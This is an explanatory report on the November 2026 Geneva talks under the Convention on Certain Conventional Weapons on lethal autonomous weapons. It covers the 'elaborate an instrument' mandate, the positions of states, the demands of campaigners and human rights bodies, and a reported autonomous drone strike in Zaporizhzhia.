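# Campaigners' and human rights bodies' verdicts on the November 2026 autonomous weapons talks

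## What did the Geneva conference decide?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". In November 2026 diplomats spent a week in Geneva arguing over whether to open negotiations on a treaty about them. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They made no commitment to binding rules and missed the 2026 deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set for launching negotiations.

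Autonomous weapons are harder to define than the nickname "killer robots" suggests. Edwards, in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026), distinguished software that helps an operator find targets from a weapon that picks and attacks them without further approval. Government experts have worked for years on a description that separates the two. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. (Diplomats use "LAWS" to mean lethal autonomous weapons systems.) The version they settled in September 2026 excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the moment. Under that wording, a missile that steers itself towards a vehicle would fall outside the definition if an operator had chosen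 both the vehicle and the time.

### The convention and its consensus practice

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 states parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in five attached protocols, separate agreements that bind only the states that accept them. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. One protocol, from 1995, bans blinding laser weapons and is reputed to have done so before anyone used them. It had 111 parties by May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The most recent protocol, from 2003, covers explosive remnants of war.

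The CCW's main meeting is the Review Conference, normally held every five years, and the November meeting was the seventh. Between these conferences, a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of state delegations, discusses autonomous weapons within the limits of its mandate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in 2023 the states parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group narrowly finished this work on 4 September 2026. That day, three diplomats told Le Poidevin, of Reuters, that opposition from the United States and Russia had put agreement in doubt, even though the text was non-binding.

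The elements are fairly general. States should use these weapons under responsible human command, set suitable limits on an operation's scale, types of target, duration and area, and keep the ability to switch a weapon off where feasible. They should guard against biased data and operators trusting the machine too much, and nobody may shift responsibility onto a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained in a working paper that the experts had agreed on no actual prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly restated general principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It said the text lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. According to the ICRC, the second ban had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

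The CCW decides all of this by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state party objects. Unlike many international bodies, it cannot fall back on a majority vote when talks stall, even over procedure, as Magnus Løvold explained in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (2026). Much of the detailed public record of the conference comes from reporting by Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The same article cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". The experts' draft included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a late objection to one paragraph could reopen all the others.

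Unlike the Geneva conference, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, takes votes. On 29 October 2026 it adopted a resolution, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, calling on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. In Geneva, either the United States or Russia could have blocked the same wording on its own.

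### The rival proposals

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted the expert group to negotiate a new protocol over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft that year. Their plan contained no specific prohibitions, Løvold noted in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Negotiators would have started from the elements the experts agreed in September. The seven argued in their working paper that the remaining disputes belonged in a negotiation and that another round of discussion would only repeat the last one. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also submitted a paper urging the CCW to pursue a legally binding instrument without delay.

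Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a draft mandate on 23 October that also aimed at a protocol but gave negotiators longer, until 2028. He and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who was to preside over the conference, began closed consultations on 28 October, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Schialer's draft became the basis for most of the bargaining in November.

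The United States instead proposed, in a working paper of 4 November, five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that governments could adopt and revise such a text quickly, without waiting for ratifications, and that there would be no separate set of rules for countries that had ratified a treaty. It also said that existing law already covers these weapons and that nobody had shown a need for new prohibitions.

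Several European governments took positions in between. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Politico's reporting as summarised by Stanciuc in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Both proposals kept the talks moving without a clear promise of a treaty.

Russia offered no comparable plan. It preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia maintained at the conference that international humanitarian law already governs the technology, and cited a paper it had submitted in 2024. In that paper, Russia argued that the experts must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests within the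 consensus framework.

Israel had voted against the October resolution. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel also resisted binding rules at the conference, as did the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. This account comes from other delegations and deserves some caution, but the claim about Japan fits what its government told the UN in May 2024, that it wanted "effective rules" and not legally binding provisions.

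The main proposals compare with the eventual decision as follows.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft mandate | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
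| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

### The dispute over observers

Before delegates could discuss these plans, they argued about who was allowed to speak. The European Union is not a party to the CCW, although all 27 of its members are. It has attended as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995, and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

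On 12 and 13 November, the Thursday and Friday before the conference, two smaller annual CCW meetings were due to review the protocols on mines and booby traps and on explosive remnants of war. Russia would agree to their agendas only if observers accepted new limits. Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state party complained of a breach, the whole segment would stop.

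Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, replied that such terms would create "a prospective veto" on observers' statements. Germany and other member states objected that one delegation would be taking over the chair's powers. The United States, which sided with Russia on the substance, also objected to the conditions, as did Panama and Britain. Both meetings ended without an agenda. Russia's complaint was aimed at the EU, but the conditions would have applied equally to the Red Cross and campaign groups.

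Attempts at compromise over the weekend failed. When the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda as well, according to Arete News' report from the opening session, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates instead talked informally behind closed doors, which allowed discussion of autonomous weapons to continue but excluded the EU and the other observers.

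The final document records that the states parties could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, and that they dropped the opening part of their final declaration for lack of agreement. It does not name any country as responsible.

### From "protocol" to "instrument"

On Tuesday Pakistan said that the conference faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority backed Schialer's mandate early in the week and that about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. The article is partisan in tone and relies in places on what delegates said in corridors, but it is the only published account cited here that follows the text hour by hour.

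By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegates had also qualified the purpose of the new text, which would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would develop new rules only "where necessary".

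On Friday afternoon another proposal appeared on screen in the closed meeting, for a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow permitting "negotiations" of any kind.

During the night the treaty's supporters gave ground in stages. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about 2:00 on Saturday the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate",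 and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30, according to NPR's account, which Stanciuc also summarises. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries pushing for rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

### What the mandate means

The conference adopted its final document with oral amendments, and the UN is to issue it as CCW/CONF.VII/11. The UN's disarmament office has posted the adopted version, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. Its central instruction is for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without prejudging its nature. The instrument should spell out which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states can put them into practice.

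To elaborate a text is to work it out in detail. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces a press release in which the Swiss foreign ministry described the result as a mandate to "begin drafting an instrument". The group already had to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" under its 2021 mandate, quoted in a report by the GGE on LAWS (2022). The experts had to produce measures in 2021 and a set of elements in 2023, but now they have to produce a whole document.

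Losing the word "negotiate" perhaps matters little in day-to-day work, because delegations that draft a common text under a consensus rule will bargain over every line, whatever word is in the mandate. But "negotiate" would have carried a political commitment, an acknowledgement that states were working towards an agreement they meant to conclude. That is presumably why Moscow would not accept it.

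The noun matters more. A protocol to the CCW is binding on those who join it, so a mandate to negotiate one settles the legal form from the start. An "instrument" could be a protocol, but it could also be a political declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines. By 2:00 on Saturday the draft still contained "negotiate" but had lost "protocol", and Løvold judged that it was no longer a mandate for a treaty. On this reading, supporters of a treaty made their largest concession before Russia's last objections. Deleting "prohibitions and restrictions" at 3:30 was probably the second largest, because those words would have obliged the drafters to forbid or limit something.

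The experts are instead to consider how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, what measures would help states carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. Their report must also make a recommendation on the legal nature and form of the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol, so a treaty remains possible under this mandate.

The expert group must agree on its report, including any recommendation, by consensus, and the states parties must then decide by consensus what to do with it. A single government can therefore prevent a binding protocol at either stage. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have left that power in place, since any state could still have refused the finished draft. But opponents would have had to reject a complete treaty text after a process whose purpose they had accepted, whereas under the adopted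 mandate they need only decline to recommend a protocol.

As 日本時事新聞 observed, the timetable's 2028 end point matches Schialer's proposal and its ten days a year match the American one. That gives the experts twenty days in all, compared with the thirty Schialer proposed and the twenty-five that the seven states wanted for 2027 alone. The UN estimates that a ten-day round costs $348,700. The conference also approved one additional full-time post in the small office that supports the convention.

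The group will meet in Geneva from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the states parties on progress at their annual meeting, from 10 to 12 November 2027. The report, including any recommendation on legal form that the experts agree on, will go to the annual meeting in 2028.

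## What did Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch ask for beforehand?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of more than 300 non-governmental organisations and academic partners that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition, coordinated it until 2021, and still sits on its steering committee with Amnesty International, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Human Rights Watch also chairs the campaign behind the 1997 treaty banning landmines, and it helped secure the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. Because the three organisations work together, their agreement on the talks is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be.

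### A mandate to negotiate

Stop Killer Robots set out what it wanted most precisely in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing for governments. The campaign asked the Review Conference to order negotiations on a protocol and said one year was enough to finish them. It rejected another round of discussions: "Further discussion to reach greater consensus at the CCW is not enough." Of the main plans that reached Geneva, only the seven-state proposal met both conditions, and the text the conference adopted meets neither.

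The campaign also planned for a veto. Article 8 of the convention lets any state party submit a written proposal for a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees (at least 65 parties, by Stop Killer Robots' count), a negotiating conference follows, which states outside the CCW may attend. The campaign told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than which forum they used.

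Human Rights Watch had been more particular about the forum. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), its report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, recommended negotiations that take decisions by vote, keep to clear deadlines and include civil society. The CCW does not take decisions by vote, but by 2026 Human Rights Watch was asking it for a mandate, presumably because the Review Conference was the nearest opportunity and the experts had a draft almost ready.

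Bonnie Docherty, who spoke for the organisation at the experts' final session on 1 September, urged states to adopt that draft as it stood or strengthen it. Anything less, she said, "would undo the progress" of 12 years of discussion. In her statement, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she gave most weight to the paragraph on human control, which included a rule that only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission. She also wanted states to keep the requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. She was concerned that the draft had no ban on weapons that target people and no reference to human rights law, but said those changes could wait for the negotiations.

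States weakened the draft before adopting it, in a session that ran into the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the four qualities Docherty had listed. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas the draft had covered all applicable international law. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" but, in the same account, still considered it a sufficient basis for launching negotiations. Docherty had set a higher standard a few days earlier. The difference suggests that the organisation cared more about starting negotiations than about the text they would start from, which fits her willingness to leave the largest gaps for later.

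Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups made a joint appeal on 12 November, four days before the conference opened. Human Rights Watch said in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to take "decisive action" would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology. A programme director at Amnesty said the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict* (2026). Because "decisive action" is vague, the August briefing is a better basis for assessing the verdicts that followed.

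### The two-tier approach

Beyond the demands about procedure, the campaign favours a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons outright and set rules for the others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* defines autonomous weapons broadly as any whose sensors and software determine exactly what they hit, where and when. Missile defences can work this way, and Human Rights Watch lists Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun among existing weapons with some autonomy. The campaigners want the treaty to cover every weapon that meets this definition so that no dangerous type escapes scrutiny, but they would not ban them all.

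Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. The campaign's examples are a weapon for which nobody can limit where or how long it operates, and a weapon that can change its own mission, such as the type of target, without human approval. They would also ban every system that uses sensors to target people, however closely someone supervises it. A gun that fires at any human shape would be illegal even if a soldier had set the area it covered and the hours it ran.

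Weapons outside the two bans would remain legal, but their users would have to understand how the weapon works and the place where they are using it. The campaign argues that without both, nobody can predict an attack's effects well enough to judge whether it is lawful. Human Rights Watch would add technical requirements, such as reliability and a way for the operator to intervene, and limits on area, time and type of target. It also wants a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force". Because this obligation covers what people do rather than a list of machines, it would also apply to future weapons and to police.

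The scheme is hard to apply because every drone already operates within some limits, if only those of its battery and range. A treaty would have to say how tight the limits must be before control counts as meaningful, and the boundary between banned and regulated weapons would depend on that threshold. The ban on targeting people is easier to apply because it depends on what the sensors are set to detect. It is also more radical, because it would forbid some attacks on enemy soldiers that are lawful today.

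Human Rights Watch said that the prohibitions in an earlier version of the experts' text largely repeated existing humanitarian law, and asked for explicit bans on weapons that target people and on weapons that inherently lack human control. The Red Cross made much the same complaint about the final text, which the experts sent to the conference without either ban. So even if the conference had agreed to negotiate from that text, the campaigners would still have had to win most of their substantive demands.

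### The human rights case

The CCW deals with war, and discussion there has mostly been about humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch argues that armies will not be the only users of autonomous weapons, and that human rights law, which also applies in peacetime, should shape the treaty. In a 2025 report, it sets out six rights and principles that it expects these weapons to violate.

The right to life in human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. UN standards for the police allow force only when necessary and in proportion to the threat, and allow officers to kill only as a last resort to protect life. A machine would have to read a face or a tone of voice to tell whether someone was dangerous, judge how much force the danger justified, and try to talk the person down before firing. Human Rights Watch doubts that it could do any of these things well. It adds that people may behave differently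 in front of a machine, which might mistake their fear for aggression. In war, a killing is arbitrary if it breaks humanitarian law, so the weapon would have to tell fighters from civilians and weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Fighters often wear no uniform, and recognising them can depend on reading their intentions.

This argument is largely a prediction about technology. Human Rights Watch accepts that the machines will improve but thinks it "implausible" that they could ever do everything the right to life requires. That is a strong claim to base on what software could do in 2025, and it is the part of the report most likely to become outdated.

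The same judgements are harder to make about crowds at a peaceful assembly. Protesters may push and shove without being violent, wear masks for privacy, or carry mock weapons as props, and a peaceful march may contain a few violent people or meet violent opponents. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, declared that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Human Rights Watch also expects some people to stay at home if they know that a government owns such weapons, even if it never deploys them.

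The objection based on **dignity** would stand even if the weapon never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that killing someone with respect for their dignity requires a person who understands what a life is worth and takes responsibility for ending it. A machine cannot do this. It matches sensor readings to a profile that people wrote long before, with no particular victim in mind. The campaigners call this "digital dehumanisation". Shells and landmines cannot respect their victims' dignity either, but Human Rights Watch sees a difference because software now makes a choice that a person would otherwise make. People can reasonably disagree about whether that difference matters morally, and better engineering will not settle the question. The dignity objection is the main reason the campaigners want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even under human control.

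**Non-discrimination.** Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. The error rate was at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was above 20 percent in one system and above 34 percent in the other two. Military records could train a weapon to treat young men as likely combatants. Disabled people may move or respond in ways that the software does not expect. One researcher tested a model that a weapon could use and found that it would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair. More training data only increased the model's confidence that the wheelchair should have been moving forwards. These results come from civilian products and research models, so they show how such errors can arise but not how often a fielded weapon would make them.

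A weapon that recognises people needs data about people, and Human Rights Watch expects developers to get it through mass surveillance, mostly without consent. It considers this neither necessary nor proportionate, and the law requires intrusions on privacy to be both. The argument is convincing for systems that recognise faces or track phones, but it applies much less to a weapon trained to find tanks or radar dishes. Human Rights Watch also acknowledges a tension with the point about discrimination, because gathering more data on marginalised groups might reduce errors but would mean watching them more closely.

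States must prosecute serious violations and provide reparations to victims. Anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime is liable in the ordinary way. It is harder to assign liability for an unlawful killing that nobody intended or foresaw. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But an operator may be unable to predict what the weapon will do, and nobody can punish a machine. Suing the manufacturer may also fail, since American law, for example, shields defence contractors from many claims. The experts' September text forbids shifting responsibility onto a machine, but does not specify which human a court should convict when no human had a guilty mind.

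The loss of "all applicable international law" from the September text therefore mattered to Human Rights Watch because it removed the legal basis in the text for most of these arguments. The mandate adopted in November also refers only to humanitarian law.

### Are the weapons already in use?

Campaigners argued that the issue was urgent because autonomous weapons had already reached the battlefield. Stop Killer Robots told governments in August that armed forces were now deploying them, "for example in Ukraine". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called them "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, were a little more careful in a joint statement, also in August, which described a race "toward greater autonomy in weapons systems" that was well under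 way, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

Some of the evidence offered for this claim concerns a different technology. Militaries increasingly use decision support systems, software that sifts data and suggests targets to a human, who decides whether to attack. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, an article from a global alliance of civil society groups, cites algorithms that generated lists of up to 37,000 targets in Gaza, then immediately says that killer robots are part of today's reality. The lists may have led to terrible harm, but the software that produced them does not fire weapons. Stop Killer Robots separated the two technologies in its briefing, putting the reports from Gaza, and others about American operations in Iran, under "military AI more broadly".

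Human Rights Watch also excludes decision support systems from the category of autonomous weapons, since a person still has to act on what they suggest. But it cites them as a warning, because an autonomous weapon might rely on the same methods with nobody checking the result. Some of these tools locate people by their mobile phones, which gives an imprecise position and cannot establish who is holding the phone. Others look for people who share characteristics with known fighters. This is a fair reason to worry about autonomous weapons, though it is not evidence that anyone has used one. The proposed treaty would not cover an officer who approves a machine's suggestions after glancing at them for a few seconds.

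The best-documented case of actual use is a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, and other outlets summarised its findings on 24 August. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and the other press summaries date the strike to 6 July. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 24 August, but its text places the attack in July, so the August date is almost certainly that of the news coverage.

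The case that this drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from it and others of the same Molniya type. According to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, the drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The stored data were unencrypted, so the experts could see images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of object the system had learned to attack.

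The code is the most important item on this list. A drone without an antenna might be following a fixed route to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades, but that would not easily explain software that recognises categories of target. According to The Insider, another Russian investigative outlet, Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin. But the reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. The account of that drone's software depends on Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. Autonomy seems likely, but the OECD entry goes too far in calling this one of the first "confirmed" cases.

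It is also less clear than the headlines suggest how much the drone decided for itself. Operators reportedly sent it to the petrol station, and on the final approach it selected its own aim point, apparently the propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching them, killing three people. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports instead that it hit a wall.

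Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the experts' September definition depends largely on what counts as its "specific target". If the target was the petrol station, Russia could argue that a person had chosen it and that the drone was not an autonomous weapon, but if it was the tanks, the drone qualifies. The campaigners' two tiers do not give an obvious answer either. The drone was looking for tanks, so the ban on targeting people would not apply, and its programmed destination put some limit on where it could strike. But nobody could call it back, and Human Rights Watch treats the ability to do so as an essential part of control. A treaty would have to resolve cases like this one, which are likely to become common. So far, both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator has already picked. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing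 autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine has run its own tests in Crimea, from which Meduza reported no known deaths.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia oppose a treaty, arguing that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. According to EU diplomats, Israel also resisted binding rules, but their account does not explain why.

The argument is strong where a machine does something that would be illegal for anyone. Whatever the technology, soldiers must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm, and not attack an enemy who has surrendered or is out of the fight through wounds. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) cites the last of these rules. Commanders may not use a weapon anywhere it cannot comply with these rules, and many states must also review the legality of new weapons before fielding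 them. For example, if the Zaporizhzhia petrol station was a civilian site, sending a drone there was already unlawful, whether a person or a machine picked the aim point. A new treaty would not have made it more unlawful, and Russia would probably not have joined one.

Campaigners usually reply that machines are bound to break the existing rules. Human Rights Watch (2024) told the UN Secretary-General that autonomous weapons could not interpret the subtle cues that distinguish civilians from fighters, and lacked the judgement to weigh civilian harm as circumstances change. If so, existing law already forbids such weapons in most settings, and the United States could accept the argument without conceding that a treaty is needed. The objection would no longer apply if the software proved good enough to make these judgements.

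Their case is stronger where existing law has no clear answer. The law does not specify how long a weapon may search, over how large an area, or how well its user must understand it. Two governments can apply the same general duty in good faith and reach very different limits, and neither can easily show that the other has broken the law. States created the CCW because they found general principles insufficient for particular weapons. They banned blinding lasers by name, for example, even though the law already prohibited unnecessary suffering. Existing law also leaves a gap in accountability, because the main war crimes require intent or knowledge and an unforeseen malfunction involves neither. A treaty could make it an offence to deploy a weapon without the required controls, and prosecutors could prove that offence without showing that anyone meant to kill civilians.

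Existing law helps least with weapons that target people. Humanitarian law lets soldiers kill enemy fighters and doesn't require a human to make each choice. Restating the current rules more clearly would therefore not be enough for states that consider automated killing wrong in itself. They need a new prohibition, but other states have no reason to agree to one if they accept automated killing as long as the machine hits the right people.

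Some policymakers would welcome non-binding guidance on how existing law applies, because it can influence behaviour and prepare the ground for later rules, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Others fear that a modest agreement would use up the political will for a stronger one. Stop Killer Robots sided with the second group in August, when it told governments that only negotiations on a binding text would be enough.

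## What did Michael O'Flaherty and the UN's human rights chief call for?

On 13 November 2026, three days before the Review Conference opened, Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, and Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, separately asked governments to agree on a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had made a similar appeal in August. All four wanted binding rules, but they differed on what states should ban and how soon.

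### The commissioner's office

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and has more members, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. Its governments created the commissioner's post in 1999. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, elects the commissioner for a single six-year term, so commissioners don't need to court governments for re-election. O'Flaherty, an Irish lawyer who previously ran the EU's human rights agency, became commissioner in April 2024.

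The commissioner visits countries, publishes recommendations and can submit comments in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. He cannot rule on complaints or give governments orders, so his statement on military AI was non-binding advice to governments.

### O'Flaherty's statement

In the Council of Europe's *AI in conflict* (2026), subtitled "the time to disarm AI is now", O'Flaherty asked readers to imagine algorithms turning the selection of military targets into an automated "factory of targets" that follows individuals to their families. Pope Leo XIV had already used the word "disarm" in an appeal, which *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) applied to autonomous weapons in August.

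The factory closely resembles what +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, reported from Gaza in 2023 and 2024. Its sources said Israeli software generated targets in bulk and alerted officers when a suspect went home. Those programs were decision support systems, not autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of O'Flaherty's argument also concerns this wider use of AI.

The fullest account comes from the Spanish news agency EFE, whose report Romania's state agency, Agerpres, carried as *Consiliul Europei cere 'dezarmarea' Inteligenței Artificiale de uz militar* (2026). O'Flaherty said that armed forces were building AI into everything from gathering intelligence to choosing weapons. He warned that the systems can be opaque and unpredictable, and may rely on outdated or biased data. For example, a database might still list a building as a barracks years after it became a school, and an officer who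 sees only the software's recommendation would have no reason to doubt it.

He also doubted that having a person in the process was enough. Operations can move too fast for operators to verify a target or consider whether an attack is lawful. Control can become a formality when soldiers defer to a machine they believe is more accurate than they are. O'Flaherty expected this to lead to more unlawful attacks and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for them.

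These are good reasons to worry about military AI, but many of them concern decision support, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. O'Flaherty seems to have recognised this, because he also asked governments to regulate other military uses of AI. His argument about hurried officers and excessive trust supports that request better than it supports the treaty.

O'Flaherty conceded that uncrewed and AI-supported systems can help protect civilians or reduce military casualties if people use them responsibly, according to a report by the Hungarian agency MTI that Ancsy (2026) reproduced in *Európa Tanács*. The United States went further in its November working paper, arguing that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risks to civilians compared with weapons that lack them, and that states should not hamper "responsible innovation", as Edwards reported.

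The United States and O'Flaherty both accepted that the technology could do some good if used responsibly, but they disagreed about who should decide what counts as responsible. The United States would leave that to each country under existing law, while O'Flaherty wanted a common legal standard. His concession was also broader and vaguer than the American claim. It included drones that a person flies and software that only gives advice, so it doesn't show that he thought autonomous weapons would save lives.

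### How far he called for a treaty

The two news agencies give different impressions of how firmly O'Flaherty asked for a treaty. MTI reported that he called the Geneva meeting an opportunity to establish in law the principle that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force and take responsibility for it. MTI mentions a treaty only when describing what governments were meeting to discuss.

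EFE reports that O'Flaherty asked governments to support urgent negotiations, with precise deadlines, on a legally binding international instrument on autonomous weapons. The accounts don't contradict each other, and EFE's wording is too specific to be a loose summary of a vaguer appeal, so it is fair to count him among those who called for a binding treaty.

His other requests were weaker. He wanted states to make progress on regulating other military AI, but neither agency reports that he asked for a treaty on it. The agencies also don't report that he named a type of autonomous weapon to ban or a year by which negotiations should end. He said companies that supply military AI must also respect human rights, but apparently didn't propose a way to enforce this.

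The mandate that states adopted on 21 November falls short of this appeal on the main point, because its 2028 deadline is for a report on an instrument that may not be binding. It also does not mention the other military uses of AI that took up much of O'Flaherty's statement.

### The Council of Europe's own record

O'Flaherty works for the Council of Europe, which has little authority over weapons because its 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work. Its Parliamentary Assembly still addressed autonomous weapons in Resolution 2485, in January 2023. The resolution treated them as a matter for European human rights law as well as humanitarian law, and supported international regulation to preserve human control. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments.

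The Council does make binding treaties, and in September 2024 it opened one on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. The convention excludes national defence, and a separate clause lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It could therefore cover an image-recognition program used by a hospital but not the same program used by an army. According to the Council of Europe's *Further reading*, the Council's handbook on AI covers the courts, policing, border control, democratic processes, healthcare, welfare, education and employment, but has no chapter on defence.

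This makes it easy for opponents of a treaty to reply that O'Flaherty was asking governments to accept in Geneva what they had kept out of their own convention two years earlier. The reply has some force, but the exclusion follows a limit the Council has had since 1949, so it is poor evidence that these governments think military AI needs no rules. A convention drafted in Strasbourg would also have done little about Russian or Chinese weapons, which is a good reason to negotiate through the UN.

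The Council has more authority over the technology's use off the battlefield, because European human rights law plainly applies to the police and border guards of member states. O'Flaherty warned that police and border guards could adopt tools developed for war, for example to watch demonstrations, and that armed groups could get hold of them.

The European Convention on Human Rights can apply to soldiers too, even though the Council of Europe's statute excludes defence. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated the right to life by failing to properly investigate the deaths of Iraqi civilians during British operations in Basra. Relatives of someone killed by a member state's autonomous weapon could perhaps bring a similar case. The families of the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia could not, because the Council expelled Russia in March 2022 and the Convention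 stopped binding it that September.

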